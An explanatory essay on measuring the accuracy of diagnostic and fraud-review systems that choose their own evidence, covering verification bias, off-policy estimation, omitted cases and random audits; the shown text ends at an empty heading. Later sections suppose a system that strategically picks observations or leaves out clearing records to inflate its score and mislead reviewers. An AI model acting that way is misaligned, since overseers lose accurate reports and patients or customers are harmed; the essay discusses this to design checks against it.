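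The records fit both explanations equally well. More records of the same kind would make the 20% and the 5% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between 200 and 80. A hospital that can't rely on either assumption therefore can't get an estimate, however many such records it has.

The assumptions are more believable for some tests than for others. Drawing blood for a troponin test hardly changes a patient, but an angiogram sometimes does. Agniel and colleagues' finding about the hour of a blood test suggests that the assumption about doctors' choices is harder to defend.

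An analyst can correct for some hidden reasons for ordering a test if testing has no direct effect. Suppose doctors consider blood pressure before ordering an angiogram, but the records include it for only half of the patients. The analyst can use the complete files to see how the doctors' orders depended on blood pressure, and correct for it. This method doesn't work for a doctor's impression that never appears in any file.

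Von Kleist and colleagues also assume that patients receive every test the target policy orders and that one patient's tests don't affect another patient. The first assumption fails when patients refuse a test or miss an appointment. A policy that orders far more scans than the doctors did could violate the second, because it would create a queue for the scanner that the old records don't show.

### Positivity

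Even if both assumptions hold, the records are informative only about tests that doctors sometimes ordered. Positivity requires that every observation the target policy would make was sometimes made, in similar cases, under the recorded policy. If doctors ordered the angiogram for 20% of similar patients, each recorded result is weighted to represent five patients. Weighting cannot help if they never ordered it for such patients, because there are no results to weight.

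The records need to include similar patients who received the test. A hospital might order angiograms for 20% of its chest-pain patients overall but never for those over 90. Its records can't show how a policy of ordering angiograms for everyone would perform in patients over 90.

Sequences of tests make the problem worse because the probabilities multiply. If doctors ordered a blood test for half of similar patients, a scan for 20% of those, and then an angiogram for 10% of those scanned, only 1% of patients had all three. The estimate has to count each of them as 100 patients, so one unusual patient can change it substantially.

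How much of the data an analyst can use depends on which assumptions hold. A companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), considers a target policy that only ever uses two of four available tests. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, and doctors ordered each of the four tests for half of the patients, independently of the others.

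| Assumption the analyst accepts | Usable records | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices depended only on recorded facts | Exactly the two tests and no others | 625 |
| Testing doesn't change the patient | All four tests | 625 |
| Both | At least the two tests | 2,500 |

An analyst who assumes only that doctors' choices depended on recorded facts must use patients whose doctors did exactly what the target policy would have done, because an extra test might have changed the patient. This approach comes from offline reinforcement learning, which evaluates policies from old data. It also requires knowing the order of the tests, and the companion paper assumes that the records don't show this.

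An analyst who assumes only that testing is harmless can ignore extra results, but still needs some patients with complete files to correct for hidden reasons why tests were ordered. If the analyst also assumes there were no such reasons, any file with at least the results the target policy requires is usable. Von Kleist and colleagues call their method for this case semi-offline.

The advantage shrinks as the target policy orders more tests. For a policy that always orders all four, every row of the table would show 625. The advantage can be very large for more selective policies. Von Kleist and colleagues cite a study by Caniglia and colleagues of how often to monitor people with HIV, in which assuming that the monitoring had no direct effect was equivalent to having about 50 times as much data.

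### Filling in the missing results

One example is enough to compare the three main ways of turning incomplete records into an estimate. Suppose 1,000 similar patients have a raised troponin result and 290 of them are having a heart attack. The target policy orders an angiogram for all 1,000. With the angiogram, its predictor misdiagnoses 2% of patients. Without it, the predictor answers "no heart attack" for everyone, because the probability of a heart attack is 29%, which is below 50%. Doctors ordered the angiogram for 200 of these patients, and the predictor gets 4 of those 200 wrong. The correct estimate is 2%, but the difficulty is how to handle the other 800, whose records have no angiogram result.

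The most obvious approach is imputation, or filling in the missing results. Several earlier papers filled in an average value, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose patients having a heart attack typically have an artery narrowed by 90%, and the others by 10%. The average is about 33%, which hardly any patient has. If an analyst enters 33% for all 800 patients with missing results, the predictor classes them all as healthy and misses 232 heart attacks. The estimated error rate is then 23.6% instead of 2%.

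It is better to draw varied values, so that some of the 800 get 90% and others 10%. But the analyst must then decide whether to use the known diagnosis when drawing them. If the draws ignore it, the 90% values are assigned to patients at random and the predictor misdiagnoses about 41% of the 800. Ignoring the diagnosis means assuming that the angiogram adds nothing to the other results, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test.

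If the draws do use the diagnosis, the imputed results may match it too often. An imputation model that missed the rare exceptions would give all 800 patients a result that matched their diagnosis, and the estimated error rate would be 0.4%. To avoid this, the analyst needs an accurate model of how all the test results and the diagnosis vary together, which is hard to build when there are many tests.

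Imputation has an advantage for measurements that change gradually. If a patient's temperature was 38.1 °C at noon and 38.3 °C at two o'clock, a good model can fill in the one o'clock reading with little risk. Weighting methods can't easily use that kind of knowledge.

### Weighting and blocking

The weighting approach drops the 800 patients and counts each of the other 200 five times, using the same inverse-probability principle that corrects for an active learner's choices. The four errors among the 200 then count as 20 in 1,000, an error rate of 2%, provided the analyst has estimated the 20% probability correctly.

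The semi-offline method starts by simulating the target policy on each patient's file. When the policy selects a result that is on file, the simulation reveals it. When the result is missing, the simulation blocks the selection, and the policy has to select something else or stop. Earlier researchers also used blocking but averaged the outcomes without correction.

In the example, uncorrected blocking leaves the predictor without an angiogram for 800 patients, so it misses 232 heart attacks and the estimated error rate is again 23.6%. The estimated number of angiograms is 200 instead of 1,000. These estimates greatly understate both the policy's accuracy and its cost.

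Such errors can easily lead to a bad choice between policies. A rival policy that never orders angiograms would misdiagnose 29% of these patients, and blocking gives the correct estimate for it because it never requests a missing result. The two policies' misdiagnosis rates differ by 27 percentage points, but the estimated rates differ by only 5.4. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the angiograms weren't worth the risk. Von Kleist and colleagues warn that deploying systems on the basis of such evaluations could endanger patients' lives.

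To correct for the blocking, their method gives each simulated sequence of choices a weight:

(target policy's chance of these choices ÷ simulation's chance of them) ÷ doctors' chance of having recorded at least these results.

For the 200 patients with an angiogram, the weight is (1 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.2 = 5. For the other 800, the simulation reached a diagnosis without an angiogram, which the target policy would never do, so the weight is zero. The estimates are 2% errors and 1,000 angiograms, which are both correct.

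So far, ordinary weighting gives the same answer. The semi-offline method does better when the target policy orders fewer tests than the doctors did. Suppose a patient had a low troponin result but the doctor ordered an angiogram anyway, and the target policy would have sent the patient home. The simulation never reveals the angiogram, so the file is still usable, whereas a method that requires exact matches would have to discard it.

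A single patient's file can also support many simulations. According to von Kleist and colleagues, ten recorded results allow about 10 million different sequences of tests. These simulations help train the models behind the estimate, but they don't add new patients, so if only 50 patients had the angiogram, the estimate still depends on those 50.

### What double robustness buys

Instead of weighting, an analyst can use the direct method, which trains a model to predict the eventual cost from the results so far and the next test, then averages its predictions. This fails if the cost model is wrong, just as weighting fails if the estimated chances of testing are wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods by using the weighted records to correct the cost model's predictions. In large samples, it is right if either the cost model or the estimated chances of testing are right.

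Suppose the cost model wrongly predicts a 10% error rate, or 100 errors among the 1,000 patients. For the 200 patients with angiograms, it predicts 20 errors, but the records show 4, so the prediction is 16 too high. Multiplying 16 by the weight of five gives a correction of 80, and 100 − 80 = 20 errors, which is the right answer.

Suppose the cost model is right, but the analyst wrongly thinks doctors ordered the angiogram for 40% of patients and so uses a weight of 2.5. The cost model predicts 4 errors among the 200 and the records show 4, so the correction is zero whatever the weight, and the estimate stays at 20. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 100 − 2.5 × 16 = 60 errors, or 6%, which is three times the true rate.

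Double robustness protects against one badly fitted model. It can't help if doctors acted on information missing from the records or never ordered the test, because those problems affect the data that both models learn from.

### Experiments with known answers

Von Kleist and colleagues tested the methods on 100,000 simulated records, for which they knew the true cost of every policy. At each of three times, a policy could order two tests that cost 1 unit each, and a wrong diagnosis cost 12 units. They used 40,000 records for the estimates and the rest for training. The target policies included one that ordered each test with a 50% chance, one that ordered every test, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

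When all the assumptions held, 11.71% of the records were complete. Average-value imputation and uncorrected blocking gave clearly wrong estimates. So did averaging over the patients with complete records, because those patients weren't typical. The researchers tracked the error for blocking and for complete records as the number of records grew, and it didn't go away. The semi-offline estimates came close to the true cost. For the policy that ordered half the tests, semi-offline weighting needed the fewest records to come close. For the policy that ordered every test, all the weighting methods performed identically, as expected from the theory.

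The researchers then violated the conditions one at a time. In one experiment, each test had only a 20% chance of being on record at each of the three times. A complete record needs six results, so the chance of having one was 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%, and only two or three of the 40,000 records would be complete. None of the weighting methods could estimate the cost of the policy that always ordered everything. The methods, especially the semi-offline version, did better for the policy that ordered half the tests.

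Too much testing in the records can also make some estimates unreliable. When the simulated doctors always ordered one of the tests, a target policy that sometimes skipped it had no exact matches in the records. The weighting method from offline reinforcement learning failed completely for two of the three policies, while the methods that can ignore an extra test result remained accurate.

Errors were most widespread in the experiment where each test shifted the patient's later measurements. Every method except exact matching was far off, and exact matching was slightly off, possibly because some sequences were rare.

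When the doctors' decisions to test depended on values missing from some of the records, all the weighting methods still gave estimates close to the truth. Von Kleist and colleagues caution that the errors may be larger in practice. This seems plausible, because a measurement in these simulated patients had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the same measurement at the next time point, so a hidden reason for ordering a test was only weakly related to its result. Real patients who look ill usually still look ill an hour later, so the relationship is probably stronger for them.

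The companion paper adds tests on two real data sets, about credit and income, from which the researchers deleted values by a known rule. The semi-offline estimates were again close to the truth. In the paper's simulations, when the policy ordered each test with a 10% chance, the method needed far fewer records than one that used only complete files. When the chance was 90%, it had almost no advantage.

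All of these experiments used missing values that the researchers created themselves. They show that the methods work when the assumptions hold, but not how often the assumptions hold in a hospital. Von Kleist and colleagues recommend applying several methods that rely on different assumptions and comparing the results. Agreement is reassuring, but a hidden reason for the missing values could still affect all the methods.

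### Why rarely recorded tests look uninformative

Many policies choose tests by how much they reduce entropy, so researchers also want to use old records to score policies by entropy reduction. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the obvious way of doing this is biased against tests that doctors seldom order. They give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where most patients get cognitive and blood tests, but doctors perform the invasive procedure to collect spinal fluid mainly on patients at high risk.

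A predictor can be unsure of a diagnosis after a spinal fluid test for two reasons. The test may leave real doubt about who is ill, or the predictor may have seen too few spinal fluid results to know what they mean. The usual score, called total predictive entropy, adds the two together:

total entropy = average entropy over the plausible true probabilities + uncertainty from scarce data.

Researchers call the part that would remain even with unlimited records aleatoric uncertainty, and the part due to scarce data epistemic uncertainty.

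Suppose half of the patients have the disease, so the entropy before any test is 1 bit, and each test is equally accurate for ill and healthy people. The records contain 1,000 blood results, of which 860 were right, and 4 spinal fluid results, all of which were right. Before looking at the records, the analyst considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives these figures, in bits:

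| Test | Total entropy | Due to scarce data | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, 860 of 1,000 right | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Spinal fluid, 4 of 4 right | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| A test nobody has ordered | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The blood test looks better by total entropy, but the spinal fluid test looks better once the part due to scarce data is removed. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the loss from a bad choice of this kind is never larger than the difference in scarce-data uncertainty between the best policy and the chosen one. Here the loss is about 0.04 bits and the limit is 0.10.

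The bottom row shows a weakness of the correction. There is no evidence about that test, but it appears to remove 0.28 bits of uncertainty, purely because of what the analyst assumed about its accuracy beforehand. The correction is useful for tests with few records, but it still requires positivity, which Kobayashi and colleagues also assume.

Whether total entropy is the wrong score also depends on the hospital's plans. If the hospital deploys today's predictor, which has learned from only four spinal fluid results, the predictions will be as poor on average as 0.65 bits implies. The 0.55-bit figure describes what the test could offer once the predictor had learned from many more results. That figure is the better guide for deciding which tests deserve more study, but it can make a system look better than it would be when first deployed.

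### Results with the corrected score

Kobayashi and colleagues calculate the corrected score with tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables of data and can make predictions for a new table without further training. Their method generates many plausible versions of each patient's true probability, calculates the entropy of each, and averages the entropies. The usual score includes uncertainty from scarce data because it averages the probabilities first and then calculates the entropy of that average. They handle missing results by blocking and reweighting, as von Kleist and colleagues do.

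On simulated data with known answers, the corrected scores were less biased, but they improved the choice between policies only slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues checked how often each score ranked a pair of candidate tests correctly. With 30% of the results missing, their main method was right 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points more often than total entropy, depending on the type of data. With no results missing, the difference was half a percentage point or less. The average loss from picking the wrong test hardly changed.

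The correction didn't significantly improve the ranking of policies on real data. On two public data sets, rankings were generally right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect the cause is errors in the prediction model that all the scores use.

They also used intensive-care records to predict sepsis, with policies that could order six groups of laboratory tests, such as blood gases or liver tests. The missing results in these records were real gaps left by clinicians. The correction reduced the bias, and total entropy had undervalued policies most where the correction was largest. But the corrections weren't precise enough to change which policy ranked first.

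The sepsis experiment also can't show whether the clinicians had hidden reasons for their orders. Kobayashi and colleagues assumed that the orders depended only on demographics and vital signs. They compared estimates from 500 to 1,500 records with a reference value calculated from a much larger set of the same kind of records. If clinicians ordered lactate tests for patients who looked worse than their vital signs suggested, the reference value would be wrong in the same direction as the estimates. The two could then agree closely even if both misjudged how the policy would perform on new patients.

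## Measured performance when the system decides what gets checked

After a hospital deploys a system, it can observe how the system performs on its own patients instead of estimating from old records. To do this, it must find out which of the system's judgements were right, but the system often affects which judgements anyone can check.

A hospital can calculate a system's accuracy only for patients whose true diagnosis it knows. It learns the diagnosis from a reference test, such as a biopsy, that doctors take as settling the question. The system influences who has that test, because doctors order biopsies for the patients it flags and send most of the others home, so its measured accuracy depends partly on its own choices.

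The conclusion doesn't follow if every patient gets the reference test, or if people decide who gets it without regard to the system's output. Some trials work that way, but in routine care the reference test is often too expensive or invasive to give to everyone.

### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy that arises when the result being evaluated influences who gets the reference test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described it under that name in 1983 and worked out a correction, which Alonzo explains in *Verification Bias* (2014). Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that verification bias may be one of the earliest known cases of a prediction changing the data used to evaluate it.

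Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The system flags 150 patients, of whom 80 are ill, and all 150 have the reference test. The hospital also tests a random 10% of the 850 unflagged patients. On average, the numbers are:

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Unflagged and checked | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| Unflagged and not checked | 18 | 747 | 765 |

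The hospital knows the diagnoses only for patients in the first two rows. The system flagged 80 of the 82 ill patients in those rows, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. But it flagged only 80 of all 100 ill patients, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Its specificity, in contrast, appears lower than it is. The system left 83 of the 153 healthy patients in those rows unflagged, which gives an apparent specificity of 54%. It left 830 of all 900 healthy patients unflagged, so its true specificity is 92%.

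Reweighting, which also corrected the active learner's error estimate, fixes both figures. Each checked patient in the unflagged group counts as ten, so the 2 ill patients become 20 and the 83 healthy ones become 830. Begg and Greenes's formula does the same thing with proportions:

sensitivity = P(flagged) × P(ill if flagged) ÷ [P(flagged) × P(ill if flagged) + P(unflagged) × P(ill if unflagged)].

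Here that is 0.15 × 0.533 ÷ (0.15 × 0.533 + 0.85 × 0.0235), or 80%.

If the hospital checks only flagged patients, all 80 ill patients it finds were flagged, so measured sensitivity is 100%. The hospital cannot correct this figure from its data, because it has no results from unflagged patients to reweight. Anywhere from none to all of the 850 unflagged patients could be ill, so the records are consistent with any sensitivity from 9% to 100%. A much worse system that flagged only 30 of the 100 ill patients would also score 100%.

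Measured specificity would then be 0%, since the only healthy patients with a known diagnosis are the ones the system wrongly flagged. That figure might alert somebody, but it would not appear if the hospital recorded unchecked patients as healthy. With the 10% check, specificity would then be 848 of 918, or 92%, which is almost exactly right, while sensitivity would still be 98%. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) describes how this happens as clinical evidence passes into publications and databases, where symptoms that nobody examined become hard to tell from confirmed negatives.

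The bias can also hide a decline in performance. Suppose doctors come to trust the system and check only 2% of unflagged patients instead of 10%, while the system gets worse and flags only 60 of every 100 ill patients instead of 80. The checks find an average of 0.8 of the 40 patients it misses, so measured sensitivity is 60 ÷ 60.8, or 98.7%. That is about a percentage point higher than before, although true sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%.

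Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### What the correction depends on

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses data on 2,688 patients who had a SPECT heart scan. Only 471 of them had an angiogram to check the result: 30% of those with an abnormal scan and 3.5% of those with a normal one. Correcting for this uneven checking with Begg and Greenes's method lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 82% and raises its estimated specificity from 14% to 59%.

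Those corrected figures assume that doctors chose whom to check based only on the scan result. Another method, which allows the choice to depend on whether the patient was ill, gives a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 64%. Choosing between the two sets of figures requires a judgement about how the doctors picked patients.

This matters even more in one of Alonzo's examples, a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound test of the heart under stress. Correction lowers the test's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. Only 28 of the 407 patients with a normal result had an angiogram, and 15 of the 28 had diseased arteries. The correction assumes that the same proportion of the other 379 had diseased arteries. That is hard to believe, because doctors presumably had a reason to order an invasive test after a normal result. The 24% figure is therefore probably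 too low. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the records are consistent with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%.

Alonzo also points out that two other measures, the share of flagged patients who are ill and the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, are free of this bias if checks depend only on the system's output. In the worked example, these shares are 53% and 98%, both among the checked patients and among all patients. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that both measures also become unreliable when other information about the patient affects who gets checked.

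Suppose doctors choose which 85 unflagged patients get the reference test and, by picking those who look unwell, include 10 of the 20 who are ill. Only 88% of the checked patients are then healthy, and reweighting would put the system's sensitivity at 44%, which is too low. If doctors checked the healthiest patients instead, the estimate could be too high. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* reports that few patients whom an AI system rated low-risk had cancer, but cautions that tissue samples came mainly from patients referred for further investigation.

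Choosing patients at random avoids this problem, but the checks may find too few missed cases to give a reliable estimate. In the worked example, the 85 checks have about a 12% chance of finding none of the 20 missed patients, which would put corrected sensitivity at 100%. Finding one would put it at 89%, and finding three would put it at 73%.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated a screening programme in which 10% of 5,000 people had the reference test. The test being studied had a 75% chance of ranking an ill person above a healthy one, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 58% and 86%. A study of 100 people who all had the reference test would have been about as precise. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed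 case among the women checked would have reduced it to 70%.

### Diseases that show up later

For some diseases, a hospital can learn about missed cases by waiting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. Doctors had found 876 cancers through the original screening. Over 39 months of follow-up, doctors found another 1,125, either between screenings or at the next one.

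The system flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 54.1% of all the cancers, including those found later. The first human reader caught 43.7% of all the cancers, so the system still compares well. The system's two figures differ because human readers had decided which women to recall for further tests. The first figure therefore excludes the cancers those readers overlooked, and the system flagged only about a quarter of them.

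The lower figure may be too low, since some of the later cancers may have been too small to see on the original mammogram or may not have existed yet. But the comparison shows how much a score can depend on who gets checked and for how long. A hospital that reported only cancers found at screening would greatly overestimate how reassuring a clear result is.

### Fraud review

The same argument applies to insurance and tax fraud, where the reference test is a full investigation or audit. Suppose the 1,000 cases are insurance claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and investigators examine only the 150 that the system flags and confirm fraud in 80. The insurer can report that 53% of its investigations found fraud, but it does not learn about the other 20 fraudulent claims, which it paid.

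Waiting for missed cases to surface helps less with insurance fraud than in medicine. A patient with an untreated tumour will probably see a doctor again, but a successful fraudster has reason to keep quiet, and the insurer may never notice the loss. Informants and later claims expose some frauds, but probably not a representative sample.

Investigations also vary in how thorough they are. Suppose the insurer opens a random 10% of the unflagged claims as well, but its investigators examine flagged claims more thoroughly. They prove 90% of the frauds among the flagged claims they open and 30% among the unflagged ones. On average, they prove 72 flagged frauds and 0.6 unflagged ones, and the insurer multiplies the 0.6 by ten to account for the 10% sample, which gives 6. It would then calculate a sensitivity of 72 ÷ 78, or 92%, although the true sensitivity is 80%. Reweighting corrects for how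 many cases people checked in each group, but not for how well they checked them. The same problem occurs in medicine when flagged patients have a biopsy and the others get only a telephone call a year later.

### Shrinking denominators

A system can also raise its measured accuracy by leaving hard cases out of the calculation. Suppose it judges 1,000 patients and gets 5% of the 800 easy cases and 40% of the 200 hard cases wrong. It makes 120 errors, so its accuracy is 88%. If it declines to judge 150 of the hard cases, it makes 60 errors on the remaining 850, and its accuracy rises to 93% even though none of its judgements has improved.

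Declining cases can still be right. If a specialist takes over those 150 patients and misdiagnoses 10% of them, total errors fall from 120 to 75. If the patients go home without a diagnosis, they are no better off. The system's measured accuracy is 93% either way, so the hospital also needs to know how many cases the system declined and what happened to them.

A system that chooses its own evidence can drop a case less visibly, by not ordering the test that would settle it. The case then stays inconclusive and is not counted in the system's measured performance.

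In fraud review, letting the system decide which claims to investigate can be very expensive. Suppose an insurer has 200 simple suspicious claims, of which 120 are fraudulent and worth $5,000 each. It also has 100 complicated ones involving several companies, of which 20 are fraudulent and worth $500,000 each. Investigating all 300 confirms fraud in 47% of them and uncovers $10.6 million in fraud. If the system closes the complicated claims as too uncertain to pursue, the share of investigations that confirm fraud rises to 60%, but the amount uncovered falls to $600,000.

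Recent medical studies differ in whether they include poor images in their analysis. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* left out images that were still inadequate after repeated attempts, so its accuracy figures don't cover patients whose mouths were hard to photograph. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) kept poor images of the eye, and neither the software nor the ophthalmologist who checked it could call an image ungradable.

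Vassallo and colleagues excluded 33 of their 1,085 examinations because they lacked a complete report from the ophthalmologist. Among the remaining patients, the software flagged all 25 who needed a referral, a sensitivity of 100%. It had cleared 15 of the 33 who were excluded. If one of those 15 needed a referral, sensitivity would be 96.2%, and if all of them did, it would be 62.5%. The worst case is very unlikely, but Vassallo and colleagues were right to publish it because it shows how much the missing cases could matter.

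Omitted cases and verification bias can affect the same accuracy figure. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a needle test for breast cancer. The conventional method of measuring the test's accuracy excludes "suspect" results. Correcting for patients who had no reference test lowers the test's sensitivity from 97% to 86%, and the corrected figure still excludes the suspect results.

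### Stopping at a set level of confidence

Many systems stop gathering evidence once their confidence passes a set level. Stopping this way doesn't make their stated confidence less accurate if their probabilities are correct. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and each test independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a negative result divides them by 9.

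A system that stops above 95% confidence will stop when one kind of result outnumbers the other by two. The odds are then 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence. The system will be right in 98.8% of those cases, however many tests it needed.

A system with correct probabilities can't reach an arbitrary conclusion just by testing for long enough. If it initially gives a healthy patient a 50% chance of being ill, the chance that it ever becomes 95% confident of illness is at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%, however many tests it orders.

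This protection does not hold when the model is wrong. If each test is actually right only 70% of the time, the system still stops after the same results and reports 98.8% confidence. But the true odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so its conclusion is right only 84.5% of the time.

Unstable confidence causes a different error. Suppose a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right and further tests add nothing. In each round, however, there is a 10% chance that the system's stated confidence jumps above 95% for no good reason. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one jump is

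1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The system stops at the first jump in its confidence, which makes it stop when it is overconfident. It reports more than 95% confidence in a diagnosis that is still only 70% likely to be right.

Hospitals and insurers may never notice these errors if they save money by sending only the uncertain cases to a specialist or investigator, because the confident mistakes then go unchecked. Checking a fairly small number of confident cases would reveal them. Among 100 cases with a stated confidence of 98.8%, the correct model would be wrong about once, and the model that overrates its tests would be wrong 15 or 16 times.

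### One-sided files

A person often has to approve the system's recommendations, such as an operation or the refusal of an insurance claim. This review protects people less if the reviewer sees only a file that the system prepared and that contains mostly evidence for its recommendation.

A classic argument in economics suggests that sceptical readers can protect themselves. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. The argument assumes that a seller can prove the product's quality at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie.

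Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had average quality, which is 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove it to get a better price. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove their quality too, and then, for the same reason, so would sellers with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller has a 1.

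By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows the system has a patient's scan should be suspicious if a file recommending surgery doesn't mention the scan. The argument fails when the reader doesn't know what the system could have observed, because a missing result may mean there was nothing to report.

For example, suppose half of the claims that an insurer's system flags are fraudulent, and repair-shop records would always show which ones. The system obtains those records for 60% of the flagged claims, whether or not they are fraudulent. It includes them in the file when they point to fraud and leaves them out when they clear the customer. Out of 100 files, 30 contain incriminating records and 70 contain no records. Those 70 consist of:

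- 20 fraudulent claims for which the system had no records
- 20 honest claims for which it had no records
- 30 honest claims whose records it left out.

When a file has no records, a reviewer who understands all this will put the chance of fraud at 20 in 70, or 29%, while one who doesn't know that such records exist will leave it at 50%. A log of every record the system obtained would let the reviewer clear the 30 honest customers completely.

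This is a particular problem with general-purpose language models, because nobody has a list of all the evidence that an agent writing its own searches could have found.

Requiring the system to disclose everything it finds isn't enough either, because it can avoid looking. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits.

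Now suppose the prosecutor can choose the investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor picks one that implicates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it implicates those 30 and 30 innocent people. An implicated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a judge who convicts at 50%. The judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though the prosecutor hid nothing and the judge reasoned correctly. If the investigation had implicated only guilty defendants, the judge would have convicted only those 30.

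A medical system could do the same without reporting any false results. It could order blood tests that are abnormal in many illnesses and skip the scan that could rule out its preferred diagnosis.

A one-sided file also affects measured performance if the reviewer's decision counts as the true answer. Suppose fraud reviewers confirm all 80 real frauds among 150 flagged claims, but the files also lead them to confirm half of the 70 honest ones. Then 77% of the system's flags appear correct, when only 53% are. In the study of mouth lesions, the experts whose judgement served as the reference saw the AI's output first, and *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* acknowledges that this may have exaggerated their agreement with the AI.

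### Bias with and without intent

These things can happen even when a system isn't trying to look good. Verification bias follows from the ordinary practice of testing people who seem likely to be ill, and a system may gather one-sided evidence because it searches badly.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), language models answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Six of the nine models with usable results were less accurate in these trials, by 15 to 44 percentage points, and the other three showed no detectable effect. Of the six, three found or opened much less of the evidence against the suggestion, while three usually opened that evidence but still gave more wrong answers.

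If a model opened the opposing evidence but misjudged it, a reviewer who reads the full record can catch the mistake. But when the model never found that evidence, the record looks consistent and the reviewer has little reason to doubt it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also studies bias at this earlier stage, when a model selects evidence to test its hypothesis.

In Xiao and Yu's experiments, telling models to look for opposing evidence made several of them more accurate, but one model opened more of the opposing evidence and became less accurate. The documents were very short and artificial, so the size of these effects could be quite different in real medical or fraud files.

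Using a second AI system as the reviewer may not solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists earlier studies in which AI judges favoured a hypothesis suggested in the prompt or gave more credit to claims attributed to experts. Those judges could read only what they were given, much like a human reviewer with a prepared file.

Developers can also select for a misleading score without intending to. Suppose one version of a system flags 80 of 100 ill patients, and doctors still check 10% of the patients it doesn't flag. Another version flags only 70, but its reports are so reassuring that doctors check none of the rest. The first version has a measured sensitivity of 98% and the second 100%, so a developer who keeps the version with the higher score will choose the one that flags fewer ill patients.

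A strategic system would choose its observations for their effect on its score. Its records might look the same as those of a system that is biased by accident, so evaluators would have to experiment to tell the two apart. They could give a system the same cases twice, and tell it the second time that unflagged cases will also get a reference test. An accidental bias should stay about the same, while a strategic system would have a reason to flag more doubtful cases. A change in behaviour would show that the system's choices depend on what it expects people to check, but it wouldn't prove intent, since being told about the extra tests might make any system more careful.

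## Keeping some observation outside the system's control

Many of the errors described so far persist because the system influences the evidence that would reveal them. Telling a model to save money, or giving one of its roles a veto over expensive tests as MAI-DxO does, may improve what it orders, but the system still controls the evidence. A hospital or tax authority can instead arrange for some observations to be chosen without the system's involvement.

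### Random audits

The most direct remedy for verification bias is to give the reference test to a random sample of the cases the system passed over. Suppose a hospital checks 300 of the patients whom its system cleared and finds no missed disease. If 1% of the cleared patients were ill, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate (the share of cleared patients who are ill) is below about 1%. If *n* checks find no misses, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

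For a rare disease, an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate is weak. Suppose the system clears 9,500 of 10,000 patients and flags the other 500, of whom 80 are ill. If 1% of the cleared patients were ill, the system would have missed 95, so its sensitivity could be as low as 80 in 175, or 46%. In a large population, lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a miss, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

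Random checks also help groups that a system has stopped testing. In the earlier example, a hospital stopped testing a group after finding only two cases in 40 tests. If it tested a random 50 people from that group each year, it would find about five cases a year. On average, its estimate would rise to 7.8% after one year and 8.6% after two. Ordinary testing would resume after the second year because the estimate would then be above the 8% threshold.

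The burden falls mainly on healthy people, who make up most of any such sample. Audits also can't correct an unreliable reference test, which is a serious problem in taxation.

### Tax audits in the United States

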